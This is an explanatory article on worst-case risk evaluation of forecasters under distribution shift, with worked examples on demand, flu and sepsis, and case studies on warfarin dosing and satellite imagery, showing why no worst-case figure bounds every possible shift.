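# What worst-case risk evaluation of a forecaster leaves out: distribution shifts beyond the assessed subsample

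## Forecasters, evaluation data and distribution shift

A forecaster is a fixed model that outputs a number or a probability for an outcome observed later, such as tomorrow's temperature, whether a patient has sepsis, or how much electricity a region will use at six in the evening. Worst-case risk evaluation is a cautious way to estimate how well a forecaster will do before anyone relies on it. The evaluator takes past cases with known outcomes, finds the subset where the forecaster does worst, and reports the average error there instead of the overall average. This figure covers changes in the mix of cases already in the data, but not other ways conditions can change after deployment.

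### Loss and risk

A loss measures how wrong a single forecast was, so lower is better. The usual loss for temperature or demand is squared error, so a forecast of 18 °C on a day that reaches 21 °C has a loss of 9. The counterpart for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the day stays dry.

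Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt a weather forecaster to state anything other than what he believed. The squared difference has this property. If the true chance of rain is 70%, stating 70% costs 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, while rounding up to certainty costs 0.30. Brier's own illustration was a run of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19, against 0.42 for someone who stated 30% every time, 30% being the share of occasions on which rain fell. (He added up the squared differences for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2, and his figures are twice those of the form now usual.)

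The risk of a forecaster is its expected loss under a stated distribution. With f for the forecaster, X for its inputs, Y for the outcome, ℓ for the loss and P for the distribution of cases,

R(f; P) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

One forecaster therefore has many risks, one for each distribution it might meet. Nobody knows P, so the evaluator averages the loss over an evaluation sample, a set of held-out cases with known outcomes. Kimura and Hino (2024) explain in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that this average is an unbiased estimate of the risk if the cases come from P, because each case has an expected loss of R(f; P), and so does their mean. This argument doesn't cover any other distribution. If deployment follows a distribution Q that differs from P in a way that affects the loss, a larger evaluation sample makes the estimate of R(f; P) more precise but doesn't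 remove the difference between R(f; P) and R(f; Q), the risk in deployment.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the evaluation sample and the one that the forecaster meets in deployment. The usual division starts from two ways of writing the joint probability of inputs and outcomes,

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y),

and sorts shifts by the factor that changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models that estimate what students have learned, has it in this form.

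Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. Suppose a rain forecaster uses pressure, humidity and wind, and the evaluation year was calm but the first year of deployment is stormy. Low-pressure days become more common, but rain is as likely as before on a day with any given readings.

Under label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. Diagnosis fits this pattern because, according to *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021), the disease determines the symptoms. Suppose that 80% of patients with flu have a fever, as do 20% of other patients. When 5% of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has about a 17% probability of having it. In an epidemic, when 20% have flu, that probability rises to 50%, but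 a forecaster fitted when the rate was 5% will still output about 17%.

In a conditional shift, often called concept shift or concept drift, the same inputs lead to different outcomes. This happened to forecasters of electricity demand in the spring of 2020. Their main inputs are the weather, the time and past consumption, and the pandemic changed people's behavior, so the same inputs led to different demand. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) reports that California's grid operator over-forecast demand by 1.28% in April 2019 and by 5.39% in April 2020. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) reports errors of around 5% in the first weeks of the French lockdown and says that experts had to correct the forecasts. A shift does not always increase the size of the error, though.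 German forecasts were 3.51% too low in April 2019 and 2.49% too high a year later.

Real shifts seldom fit just one of these categories. Past consumption is an input to a demand forecaster, so in 2020 both the inputs and their relation to demand changed. The definitions also overlap. In the flu example, the frequency of flu changed, and the probability of flu given a fever changed with it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts any change in the relation between inputs and outcomes as concept shift, which would include the epidemic. The knowledge-tracing paper also requires the distribution of inputs to stay the same, which would exclude the epidemic because fevers became more common. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) adds a condition to separate covariate shift from label shift, which overlap in a similar way. The names are useful to an evaluator because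 each identifies something that stays fixed, and the standard correction for a shift relies on it.

### Reweighting, density ratio and support

That correction is reweighting. Suppose the sample has 90 calm days with an average Brier score of 0.05 and 10 storm days with an average of 0.25, so the plain average is 0.07. If 20% of days in deployment are stormy, the evaluator gives each storm day a weight of 2, because their share doubles, and each calm day a weight of 8/9, because their share falls from 90% to 80%. The weighted average is 0.09. To calculate it, the evaluator needs the new share of storm days but no new outcomes.

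The weight is the density ratio: how many times more probable a case is in deployment than in the evaluation distribution. Written w(x) = q(x)/p(x), with p and q for the densities of the inputs under P and Q, it gives the identity

E_P[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)] = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

In Kimura and Hino's derivation, the p(x) in the denominator cancels the p(x) of the sampling distribution, leaving q(x). This step works only if outcomes for given inputs have the same distribution under P and Q. For label shift, the weight is instead the ratio of outcome frequencies. In the epidemic, each flu case in the sample has a weight of 20/5 = 4, and every other case has a weight of 80/95, or about 0.84.

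An evaluator can sometimes work out those frequencies without seeing any outcomes from deployment. If 32% of the new patients run a fever and q is the share with flu, then 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.32, and q is 20%. Black Box Shift Estimation, one of the methods in Kimura and Hino's survey, applies the same reasoning to a model's predictions instead of the fever. This does not work in general for a conditional shift, because the ratio then depends on how outcomes now relate to inputs. An evaluator who has the outcomes needed to estimate that relationship can measure the risk in deployment directly.

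Large ratios make the estimate unreliable even where the assumptions hold. If storms made up one day in a thousand in the sample and one in five in deployment, each storm day would carry a weight of 200, and the estimate would depend largely on a few days. The same weights are used in model training, where Kimura and Hino describe plain reweighting as numerically unstable when samples are small. Raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1 makes it more stable but introduces bias. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes either that the ratio has an upper bound or that the analyst knows it exactly.

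And no weight helps with a case that has no counterpart in the sample. The support of a distribution is the range of cases to which it gives positive probability. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, distinguish four relations between an old and a new support: the two coincide, the old contains the new, the new contains the old, or they overlap in part. They prove that reweighting recovers the new risk when the old support covers the new one, and that it otherwise gives too low a figure. Their theorem concerns training data and a loss that is always positive, but the algebra carries over to an evaluation sample. If 5% of deployment days bring snow and the sample has no snow days, those days add nothing to the weighted sum, however bad the forecasts on them are. (With the Brier score, which can be zero,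 the figure would be right only if the forecasts for snow days were perfect.)

### Three ways to test robustness before deployment

Reweighting evaluates a forecaster for one particular deployment, and the evaluator must know or be able to estimate that deployment's mix of cases. Often nobody knows the mix yet. Nor can the evaluator expect a forecaster to handle every possible shift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) says that a model obviously cannot generalize to data with no resemblance to its training data, and that handling even all the reasonable shifts together is hard. It considers it more useful to find out where a given model works and where it fails. Three ways of doing so before deployment differ mainly in the data they need.

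The most direct way to assess a forecaster under distribution shift is to test it on independently collected datasets. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) did this for weather in *Shifts*, using data from the Yandex weather service. They trained ensembles of ten models on measurements from tropical, dry and mild temperate climates between September 2018 and early April 2019, then tested them on held-out data of the same kind and on data from snow and polar climates between mid-May and early July. The root-mean-square temperature error rose from 1.52 to 2.37 °C, and accuracy in predicting the precipitation class fell from 68.2% to 46.7%. Part of that fall may reflect a harder task, because the accuracy of always guessing the most common class also fell, from 37.9% to 30.0%. Season and climate changed together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

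In medicine this kind of test is called external validation, and Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call it important but often neglected. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a systematic review of models for intensive care, found it in only a third of the studies it covered. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random one who does not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Where studies reported the AUROC for both internal and outside data, it was often nearly 0.05 to 0.1 lower on the outside data, which is a sizeable part of the usable range.

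Such a test requires a second dataset with the same variables and recorded outcomes, and some knowledge of how the two datasets differ. Without that knowledge, the user can draw only limited conclusions about the next place of deployment, as *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) points out. Collecting further datasets that differ in planned ways is often too expensive, and some of them could not be collected ethically. For example, a lender cannot force its customers to change their spending habits to test a credit model. Outcomes may also be missing. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats the case in which this selective recording and a covariate shift occur together.

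An evaluator can test a forecaster on named subgroups without a second dataset by splitting the sample by age, sex, region or season and reporting the risk in each part. But someone must have recorded those attributes and guessed which ones matter. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, show how the guess can go wrong with a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. They plotted its squared error by age, by race, and by both together, and the joint plot showed large differences between groups that the separate plots did not. Evaluators can respond by crossing more attributes, but the groups quickly become small. If 2.1% of 10,000 patients have sepsis, five yes-or-no attributes split the sample into 32 groups with, on average, fewer than seven of the 210 sepsis cases in each. *A comparison of approaches to improve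 worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a large experiment on patient subgroups, reports imprecise estimates where groups were small and events rare.

The remaining approach is to search the existing data for a worst case. The evaluator chooses the variables by which the mix of cases may change and the share of the sample to keep, and an algorithm finds the cases, up to that share, with the highest average loss given those variables. This amounts to reweighting the sample to make the result as bad as the limit allows. The search can pick out old patients of one race in one season if their losses are highest, even if the evaluator never specified that combination. It requires outcomes for the sample, records of the chosen variables, and enough cases to estimate how the loss varies with them, but no data from the place of deployment. This makes it useful when new datasets are expensive,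 unethical to collect, or not yet possible to collect.

Subbaswamy and colleagues compared such an estimate with a model's accuracy at a second hospital. They took a sepsis model from Hospital A, where doctors ordered a lab test for 11% of patients, and used only that hospital's records to estimate how far accuracy could fall if ordering habits changed. At Hospital B, which had a similar patient population, doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients. The model was less accurate there, and its accuracy roughly matched the worst-case estimate for the subsample in which 23% of patients had the test. This is encouraging, but it is one pair of hospitals in one health network, and the researchers needed Hospital B's ordering rate to know which of their estimates to compare it with. They also note that, whichever variables are chosen, the search can change how often events occur in the data but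 cannot add events that never occurred there. Records from an emergency department therefore do not give a reliable estimate of how the same model would perform in an intensive care unit.

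## The worst-case subsample and the risk measured on it

A forecaster of electricity demand might have an average loss of 1 on ordinary days, which make up 80% of the evaluation sample, 3 on holidays (15%) and 10 on storm days (5%). The risk over the whole sample is 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.75. To find out how much worse the forecaster could do with a different mix of days, the evaluator keeps only a fraction s of the sample, chosen to make the average loss as high as possible. With s = 0.2, the worst subsample contains all the storm days and all the holidays, and its average loss is (0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 3)/0.2 = 4.75. With s = 0.1, it is half storm days and half holidays, and the average loss is 6.5. With s = 0.05, it contains only storm days, and the average loss is 10.

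Each of these figures is a worst-case risk, and the days it is measured on are a worst-case subsample. Subbaswamy and colleagues defined worst-case risk and worked out ways to estimate it, as did Li and colleagues at about the same time. Subbaswamy and colleagues write the subsample's fraction of the data as 1 − α, but Li and colleagues write it as α, so α = 0.9 means a tenth of the data in the first paper and nine-tenths in the second.

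### The selection function

The evaluator first decides which variables the search may use to pick cases. These are the selection variables, W, and in the example W is the kind of day. The held-fixed variables, Z, must have the same distribution in the subsample as in the whole sample. The example has none so far. All other variables take whatever values the selected cases have.

The search does not pick cases by their individual losses. It ranks them by conditional loss, the average among cases that share the same values of W and Z:

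μ(W, Z) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y) | W, Z].

Suppose the loss is 2 on half of the storm days and 18 on the other half. Their conditional loss is still 10, and the search cannot select the high-loss half alone. If the evaluator added a variable that separated the two halves, such as whether the storm brought down power lines, the worst-case risk at s = 0.025 would be 18 instead of 10. Adding selection variables can raise the worst-case risk but cannot lower it. Li and colleagues point out that the most cautious choice is to select by all the inputs and the outcome together.

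A selection function h(W, Z) gives the share of each kind of case that enters the subsample, from 0 for none to 1 for all. At s = 0.1 in the demand example, h is 1 for storm days, 1/3 for holidays (there is room for 5 of their 15 percentage points) and 0 for ordinary days. The worst-case risk is the highest average loss that any selection function can reach:

R_s = sup_h (1/s) E_P[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)], subject to E_P[h(W, Z) | Z] = s.

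"Sup" means the highest value, or the limit if no function attains it. The expectation adds up the losses of the selected cases, and dividing by s turns this total into an average over the subsample. Under the condition on the right, the function must select the same share s of cases at every value of Z. If no variables are held fixed, the share only has to be s overall.

### What the held-fixed variables do

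Suppose that half of the days in the demand example fall in winter and half in summer, that every storm comes in winter, and that holidays fall evenly across the year. At s = 0.05 the worst-case subsample then consists entirely of winter days. A grid operator may want to know what happens if storms become more common, but has no reason to prepare for a year without summer. Holding the season fixed rules out such a year, because the subsample must then contain 5% of the winter days and 5% of the summer days. The selected winter days are still storm days, with a loss of 10, but the worst summer days are holidays, with a loss of 3, so the worst-case risk falls from 10 to 6.5. At s = 0.2 it falls only from 4.75 to 4.5.

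Subbaswamy and colleagues show the same effect with a real diagnostic model at s = 0.6. When they let the whole distribution of inputs shift, the patients in the worst-case subsample had a substantially different age distribution from those in the data, so this subsample is relevant to a hospital with different patients. When they let only the ordering of tests shift, the age distribution hardly changed, so the subsample is relevant to a hospital that orders tests differently for similar patients.

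The choice of variables also determines what stays the same. With V for the variables in neither group, the distribution of the data factors as

P(V, W, Z) = P(V | W, Z) P(W | Z) P(Z),

and the worst case replaces only the middle factor. If W contains all the inputs and Z is empty, this is covariate shift. If W contains only the outcome and Z is empty, it is label shift. In every version the first factor stays fixed, so the calculation assumes that a storm day in deployment will bring the same average loss as a storm day in the sample.

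A change in P(W | Z) can also describe a change of policy, such as a hospital's new rule for ordering a test, but only if the variables held fixed account for whatever influences both the decision to test and what happens to the patient afterwards. Suppose doctors order the test when a patient looks unwell, and nothing in the records captures that impression. Giving more weight to tested patients then also gives more weight to sicker patients, so the worst-case risk reflects both the extra tests and the extra illness. A hospital that only tested more of its existing patients could see quite different results.

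### A limit on the density ratio

The subsample is also a reweighting of the whole sample. Let w = h/s. Since h lies between 0 and 1, w lies between 0 and 1/s, and the condition on h makes the average of w equal to 1 at every value of Z. This makes w a density ratio. The average loss in the subsample is therefore the risk in a deployment where each kind of case is w times as common as in the evaluation sample. The argument also works in reverse, because multiplying any density ratio that never exceeds 1/s by s gives a valid selection function. The worst-case risk is thus the highest risk over all such reweightings:

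R_s = sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)], subject to q(W | Z)/p(W | Z) ≤ 1/s,

where Q differs from P only in the distribution of W given Z. These distributions Q are the set of assessed shifts. For the demand forecaster, without held-fixed variables, the limits work out as follows.

| Fraction s | Largest density ratio, 1/s | Worst mix: ordinary / holiday / storm | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% / 15% / 5% | 1.75 |
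| 0.5 | 2 | 60% / 30% / 10% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0% / 75% / 25% | 4.75 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0% / 50% / 50% | 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 10 |

If a deployment belongs to the set of assessed shifts, its risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk, but it may be well below it. Suppose storms become three times as common, rising to 15% of days, while holidays stay at 15%. The largest density ratio is 3, so s = 1/3 covers this deployment, and the worst-case risk at that fraction is 3.25. The actual risk is 2.65. The worst-case risk is higher because the worst case also triples the share of holidays.

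Li and colleagues reach the same set by another route. They write the population as a mixture,

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a ≥ s,

so that Q is a group making up at least a fraction s of the present population and Q′ is everyone else. The density ratio of such a group is at most 1/a, and hence at most 1/s. On this reading the worst-case risk is the average loss of the worst-served group of at least that size. Li and colleagues connect it to the political philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle favors arrangements that do the most for the worst-off. Their reading needs no assumption about the future. If a fifth of the people who rely on a forecaster face an average loss of 4.75, that is a problem even if the population never changes.

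### The tail average and the dual formula

Without held-fixed variables, the calculation is simple to picture. The evaluator lines up the cases from the highest conditional loss to the lowest and averages the top fraction s. In finance this is the conditional value-at-risk, used for figures such as the average loss on a portfolio in the worst 5% of outcomes. If q(u) is the u-quantile of the conditional loss, the level that a share u of cases does not exceed, then

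R_s = (1/s) ∫₀ˢ q(1 − t) dt.

When many days tie at the cutoff, including all of them in the average can cover more than the fraction s. At s = 0.1 in the demand example, the cutoff is 3, the loss on holidays. Averaging every day with a loss of at least 3 includes all the holidays and gives 4.75, which is the answer for s = 0.2. The integral includes only enough holidays to make up the worst 10% of days, and gives 6.5.

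Checking every selection function would be impractical, but a dual formula reduces the problem to a search for one number:

R_s = min_η { η + (1/s) E_P[(μ(W) − η)₊] }.

The number η is a trial cutoff between the cases in the subsample and the rest. Since (x)₊ equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the expectation is the average over the whole sample of the amount by which conditional losses exceed the cutoff, counting cases below it as zero. Dividing by s averages the excess over the subsample alone, and adding η restores the part of the loss below the cutoff.

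With s = 0.1 and a cutoff of η = 3, only storm days exceed the cutoff, each by 7, so the expectation is 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 and the formula gives 3 + 0.35/0.1 = 6.5. Cutoffs of 1 and 5 give 8.5 and 7.5. The minimum is always at the (1 − s)-quantile of the conditional loss, which is the loss at the edge of the subsample.

A short calculation shows why a wrong cutoff can only give too high a figure. Because h averages s, the loss in any subsample can be split into

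(1/s) E_P[h μ] = η + (1/s) E_P[h (μ − η)].

Setting h to 1 wherever μ is above η, and to 0 wherever it is below, can only increase the last term, which then matches the term in the dual formula. So every value of η gives an upper limit on the average loss of every subsample of size s. The limit is exact when the subsample contains all the cases with μ above η and the rest of its cases have μ equal to η.

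With held-fixed variables, each value of Z has its own cutoff η(Z), and

R_s = min_η E_P[η(Z) + (1/s)(μ(W, Z) − η(Z))₊].

In the seasonal example at s = 0.05, the cutoffs are 10 in winter and 3 in summer. No loss exceeds its cutoff, and the average of the two cutoffs is 6.5, as before. All these calculations treat the conditional loss as known. In practice, the evaluator sees only one loss per case and must estimate the averages, which introduces error.

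### The certificate of robustness

An evaluator may find it easier to say what loss is tolerable than to choose a fraction. Li and colleagues therefore turn the question around and look for the smallest fraction at which the loss stays acceptable. With c for the highest acceptable loss, the certificate of robustness is

s* = inf{s : R_s ≤ c}.

Suppose the grid operator can accept an average loss of 5. Between s = 0.05 and s = 0.2, the demand forecaster's worst-case risk is 3 + 0.35/s, which equals 5 at s = 0.175, so the certificate is 0.175. Every group that makes up at least 17.5% of days has an average loss of 5 or less. The average loss also stays acceptable under any shift that makes no kind of day more than 1/0.175, or about 5.7, times as common. A smaller certificate is better because it covers smaller groups and larger shifts. The worst-case risk never rises as s grows, so a computer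 can find the certificate by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

The certificate can reverse a choice based on average loss. For example, a second forecaster with losses of 1.7 on ordinary days, 2.5 on holidays and 5 on storm days has an overall risk of 1.985, which is worse than the first forecaster's 1.75. But its conditional loss never exceeds 5, so no change in the mix of days can raise its risk above the operator's limit.

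A shift outside the certified range need not be harmful. If 40% of days became stormy and the rest were ordinary, storms would be eight times as common as before, but the first forecaster's risk would be 4.6, still within the limit. The more serious danger is that the selection variables can make a certificate look better than it should. Suppose the evaluator selected by day of the week, and storms and holidays fell evenly across the week. Each weekday would have a conditional loss of 1.75, so the forecaster would meet the limit of 5 at every fraction and earn a perfect certificate, even though its loss on storm days is 10.

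### The sepsis study

The sepsis model that Subbaswamy and colleagues tested at a second hospital was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Their data came from 278,947 emergency department visits over four years at Hospital A. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, occurred in 2.1% of the visits. They trained the model on vital signs, lab tests and demographics, and set aside 10,000 patients as the evaluation sample. The selection variable was whether doctors had ordered a lab test. The researchers held age, sex and sepsis status fixed. A wrong diagnosis counted as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, so the risk was one minus the accuracy.

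The researchers calculated worst-case accuracy for a range of subsample fractions and recorded the share of patients in each subsample who had been tested. This share rose as the fraction shrank, from 11% in the full sample to 23% at s = 0.39, which matched the share at Hospital B. If the hospitals differed only in how they ordered tests, accuracy at Hospital B should have been no lower than the worst-case estimate for that fraction. Hospital B's actual accuracy was well inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

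This single match in level was a fairly easy test to pass. The researchers used Hospital B's known ordering rate to pick the fraction. They were also testing a lower limit on accuracy, so only accuracy clearly below that limit at Hospital B would have counted against it.

The two hospitals were part of one network, but they differed in more than their testing. Sepsis was present in 2.8% of Hospital B's 96,574 visits, a rate a third higher than Hospital A's, although the analysis held the frequency of sepsis fixed. The difference in sepsis rates may have caused some of the drop in accuracy.

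The worst-case subsamples also indicated when the model fails. In smaller subsamples, the link between having sepsis and having the test was weaker. The researchers concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively, though doubling the ordering rate caused only a small decline. A second model, trained to be stable under changes in test ordering, had higher worst-case accuracy at small fractions, and its lead was statistically significant at s = 0.1 and below.

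They then compared the original model with qSOFA, a simple warning score used in hospitals. The model was more accurate at every fraction, even though the search had selected patients based on the model's errors, not qSOFA's. But accuracy is a weak measure for such a rare condition. A rule that never diagnosed sepsis would be right for 97.9% of Hospital A's patients. Because the analysis held the frequency of sepsis fixed, that rule would also score 97.9% on every worst-case subsample and look perfectly robust. The choice of loss therefore matters as much for worst-case risk as for average risk.

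### Warfarin doses

In one experiment, Li and colleagues used the worst-case risk to compare models that predict the correct dose of warfarin, which can vary tenfold between patients. Earlier research had found that plain linear regression predicted the dose as well, on average, as more complex methods. Li and colleagues tested whether this was also true for the patients whom the models served worst. They used data on 4,788 patients and measured the squared error in predicting the square root of the dose. All the inputs, including genetic markers, demographics, other illnesses and medication, served as selection variables, with none held fixed.

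Linear regression closely matched ridge regression, random forests and XGBoost (a method that builds decision trees in sequence) down to s = 0.05, or about 240 patients, which supports choosing the simplest model. But every model did much worse on small subsamples, and at s = 0.05 the loss was as much as six times the average. A clinic would see a loss that high only if nearly all its patients resembled the worst-served 5%. The experiment did not include later or outside patients, so it cannot show how close a real clinic would come to that.

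### Satellite images

The other experiment did include later data. Li and colleagues compared four models that sort satellite images into 62 categories of land use, all trained or adapted on 76,863 images from before 2014. Three had first been trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Two of these used the DenseNet design, one trained to minimize average loss (ERM) and the other with a penalty meant to make it more stable across settings (IRM). The third used a design called DPN-68. The fourth model, CLIP WiSE-FT, was built from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct category, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

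All four models classified about 60% of held-out images from the earlier period correctly. The DenseNet model with the penalty had the lowest average loss. The worst-case subsample was selected by location, region, year and cloud cover, and in a second version also by the true category. CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest worst-case risk, and its lead grew as the subsample fraction shrank. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 22,108 images from 2016–2018.

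| Model | Average loss, earlier images | Average loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Average loss in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 56% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 53% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 51% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 53% | 5.61 |

The model with the lowest worst-case risk did best on the later images by both measures. Its average loss was only slightly lower than that of the model that would have been picked using the ordinary average (2.84 against 2.94), but its advantage was much larger in Africa, where all the models were least accurate. The later data from Africa had many more images of residential buildings, so at least part of the shift there was a change in the mix of categories, which the version with the true category covers.

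However, the disagreement between average loss and worst-case risk was partly a product of the experiment's design. CLIP WiSE-FT originally had an average loss of 1.6 on the earlier images, compared with 2.4 to 2.8 for the DenseNet models. The researchers raised its loss to match that of the worst competing model, to see whether worst-case risk could identify a robust model that average loss could not. They did this by adjusting the model's temperature, a setting that makes all its probabilities more or less extreme without changing which category it ranks first. Without this adjustment, average loss would have picked the same model as worst-case risk.

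The temperature adjustment may also have helped CLIP WiSE-FT in the worst-case comparison. The model's loss rose only from 2.78 to 3.08 in Africa while its accuracy fell from 61% to 38%, which suggests that the adjustment had made its probabilities less extreme. A model with less extreme probabilities rarely has a very large loss, which keeps its worst-case risk down. The adjustment does not affect accuracy, so it does not account for the model's lead in accuracy on the later images.

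Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two weaker versions of CLIP WiSE-FT, each paired with an ImageNet model of similar accuracy and average loss. At s = 0.1, the CLIP version had the lower worst-case risk in both pairs, 3.47 against 5.05 in the first and 3.54 against 6.07 in the second. It also had the lower average loss on the later images, 2.85 against 3.36 and 3.08 against 3.68. These results are not independent confirmations, because in every comparison the better model was a version of CLIP and the other was an ImageNet model.

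The results support using worst-case risk to rank models with similar average losses. They give much less support to treating it as a prediction of the loss in deployment. In these two pairs, the worst-case figures exceeded the later losses by 0.46 to 2.39, which is consistent with an upper limit but too wide a range for a forecast. The worst-case figure was close to the later loss only in the sepsis study.

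### Later uses and regulators

Subbaswamy and colleagues wrote their sepsis study from the point of view of an outside reviewer such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software. They suggested that a reviewer could use the worst-case subsample to write a warning label for a model. The FDA funded the work with $97,144, though the paper carries a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily represent the agency's views. All three authors also took part in a related project on patient subgroups that nobody has defined in advance, described in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024).

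Regulatory practice has mostly relied on predefined groups. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* says that companies report how their products perform by age, sex, race, type of scanner or type of disease, and that these analyses generally require them to know beforehand which groups matter. The paper treats automated ways of finding such groups as a newer possibility. DRAGen, a tool in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, addresses the related problem of new populations by creating virtual samples from existing medical images to identify the kinds of errors a classifier might make.

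The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The OECD states that it does not vet or endorse the entries, so the listing is not evidence that any regulator has judged a product by its worst-case subsample.

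## Why no worst-case figure covers every shift

At s = 0.2, the demand forecaster has a worst-case risk of 4.75. This figure bounds the average loss only for deployments in the set of assessed shifts. No choice of fraction or selection variables makes that set cover every possible shift, so a grid operator could still see an average loss above 4.75.

### The argument

The worst-case risk is a maximum over the set of assessed shifts, so it doesn't bound the risk under distributions outside that set. Shifts in the set can change how often each kind of day occurs, as long as no kind becomes more than 1/s times as frequent as in the evaluation distribution, but they leave the distribution of losses on each kind of day unchanged.

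Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that such a set amounts to a ball around the evaluation distribution, if the distance between two distributions is

D_∞(Q ‖ P) = log sup_A Q(A)/P(A),

where A ranges over all events. Without held-fixed variables, the radius is log(1/s). If an event has zero probability under P and positive probability under Q, the distance is infinite, and no ball of this kind contains Q.

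Many possible deployments are not in the set. Storms could become ten times as common, a kind of day absent from the evaluation year could appear, or demand for electricity in the same weather could change.

For deployments outside the set, the evaluation data alone do not limit the average loss to anything below the loss function's maximum. That maximum is 1 for the Brier score, and squared error has none. An evaluator needs an added assumption to get a tighter limit. For example, if no new kind of day appears and the average loss on each kind stays the same, the demand forecaster's risk cannot exceed 10, its loss on storm days, however the mix changes. Past data cannot establish that these conditions will hold.

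A low worst-case risk is therefore a guarantee only if the deployment distribution lies in the assessed set, and the same kind of condition applies to sets with a different shape. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) train models to minimize the highest loss over all distributions within a chosen distance ρ of the data's distribution. They measure distance by averaging a convex function of the density ratio, so the set can include distributions with a few large ratios if most are close to 1. Their guarantee holds as long as the deployment distribution stays within ρ, and they describe how to choose ρ and the distance measure as an open question.

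### Two worlds with the same evaluation data

No calculation, including any not yet invented, can set a useful limit on loss in deployment from the evaluation data alone. Describing two worlds that produce the same evaluation data but different losses in deployment is enough to prove this.

In both worlds, the demand forecaster's evaluation year has the same weather, forecasts and demand on every day. In the first world, the following year is just like it, and the risk is 1.75. In the second, many households install batteries after the evaluation ends. Demand now differs for the same weather, and the average loss on ordinary days rises from 1 to 6. The mix of days and the losses on holidays and storm days stay the same, so the risk is 0.8 × 6 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.75.

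Any calculation that uses only the evaluation data gives the same answer in both worlds. The worst-case risk at s = 0.2 is 4.75 in each, which is a correct upper limit in the first world but too low in the second. A limit that held in both would have to be at least 5.75. If the loss on ordinary days in the second world had risen to 60, the risk would have been 48.95, and the evaluation data would have been the same. Repeating the construction with larger and larger losses rules out every limit below the maximum of the loss function.

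Inputs in deployment are often available long before the outcomes, but combining them with the evaluation data is not enough to determine a classifier's accuracy. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider an evaluator who knows the whole evaluation distribution and the whole distribution of inputs in deployment. They show that this evaluator can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if some assumption about the shift leaves a single possible distribution of outcomes for given inputs. In their example, the same evaluation distribution and the same new inputs are consistent with both a covariate shift and a label shift, and a classifier's error depends on which one occurred.

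The flu example shows how large the difference can be. In the evaluation sample, 5% of patients have flu and 23% have a fever. The forecaster gives patients with a fever a 17% probability of flu and other patients 1.3%, and its average Brier score is 0.043. In deployment, 32% of patients have a fever. This could be because a nearby clinic has started referring its feverish patients. If they are as likely to have flu as the feverish patients in the sample, this is a covariate shift, and the Brier score is 0.055. It could also be because of an epidemic in which 20% of patients have flu. This is a label shift, and the Brier score is 0.153. The forecaster receives the same inputs in the same proportions in both cases.

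Worst-case risk covers the epidemic only if the evaluator chooses the right selection variable. If the search selects by fever, the worst-case risk cannot exceed 0.144 at any fraction, because that is the average loss among feverish patients in the sample, and the epidemic's risk is 0.153. If the search selects by flu status instead, the worst-case risk at s = 0.25 is 0.153, because the worst subsample then has four times the usual share of flu cases, as the epidemic does. The evaluator would need some knowledge of what might cause the shift to choose flu status over fever.

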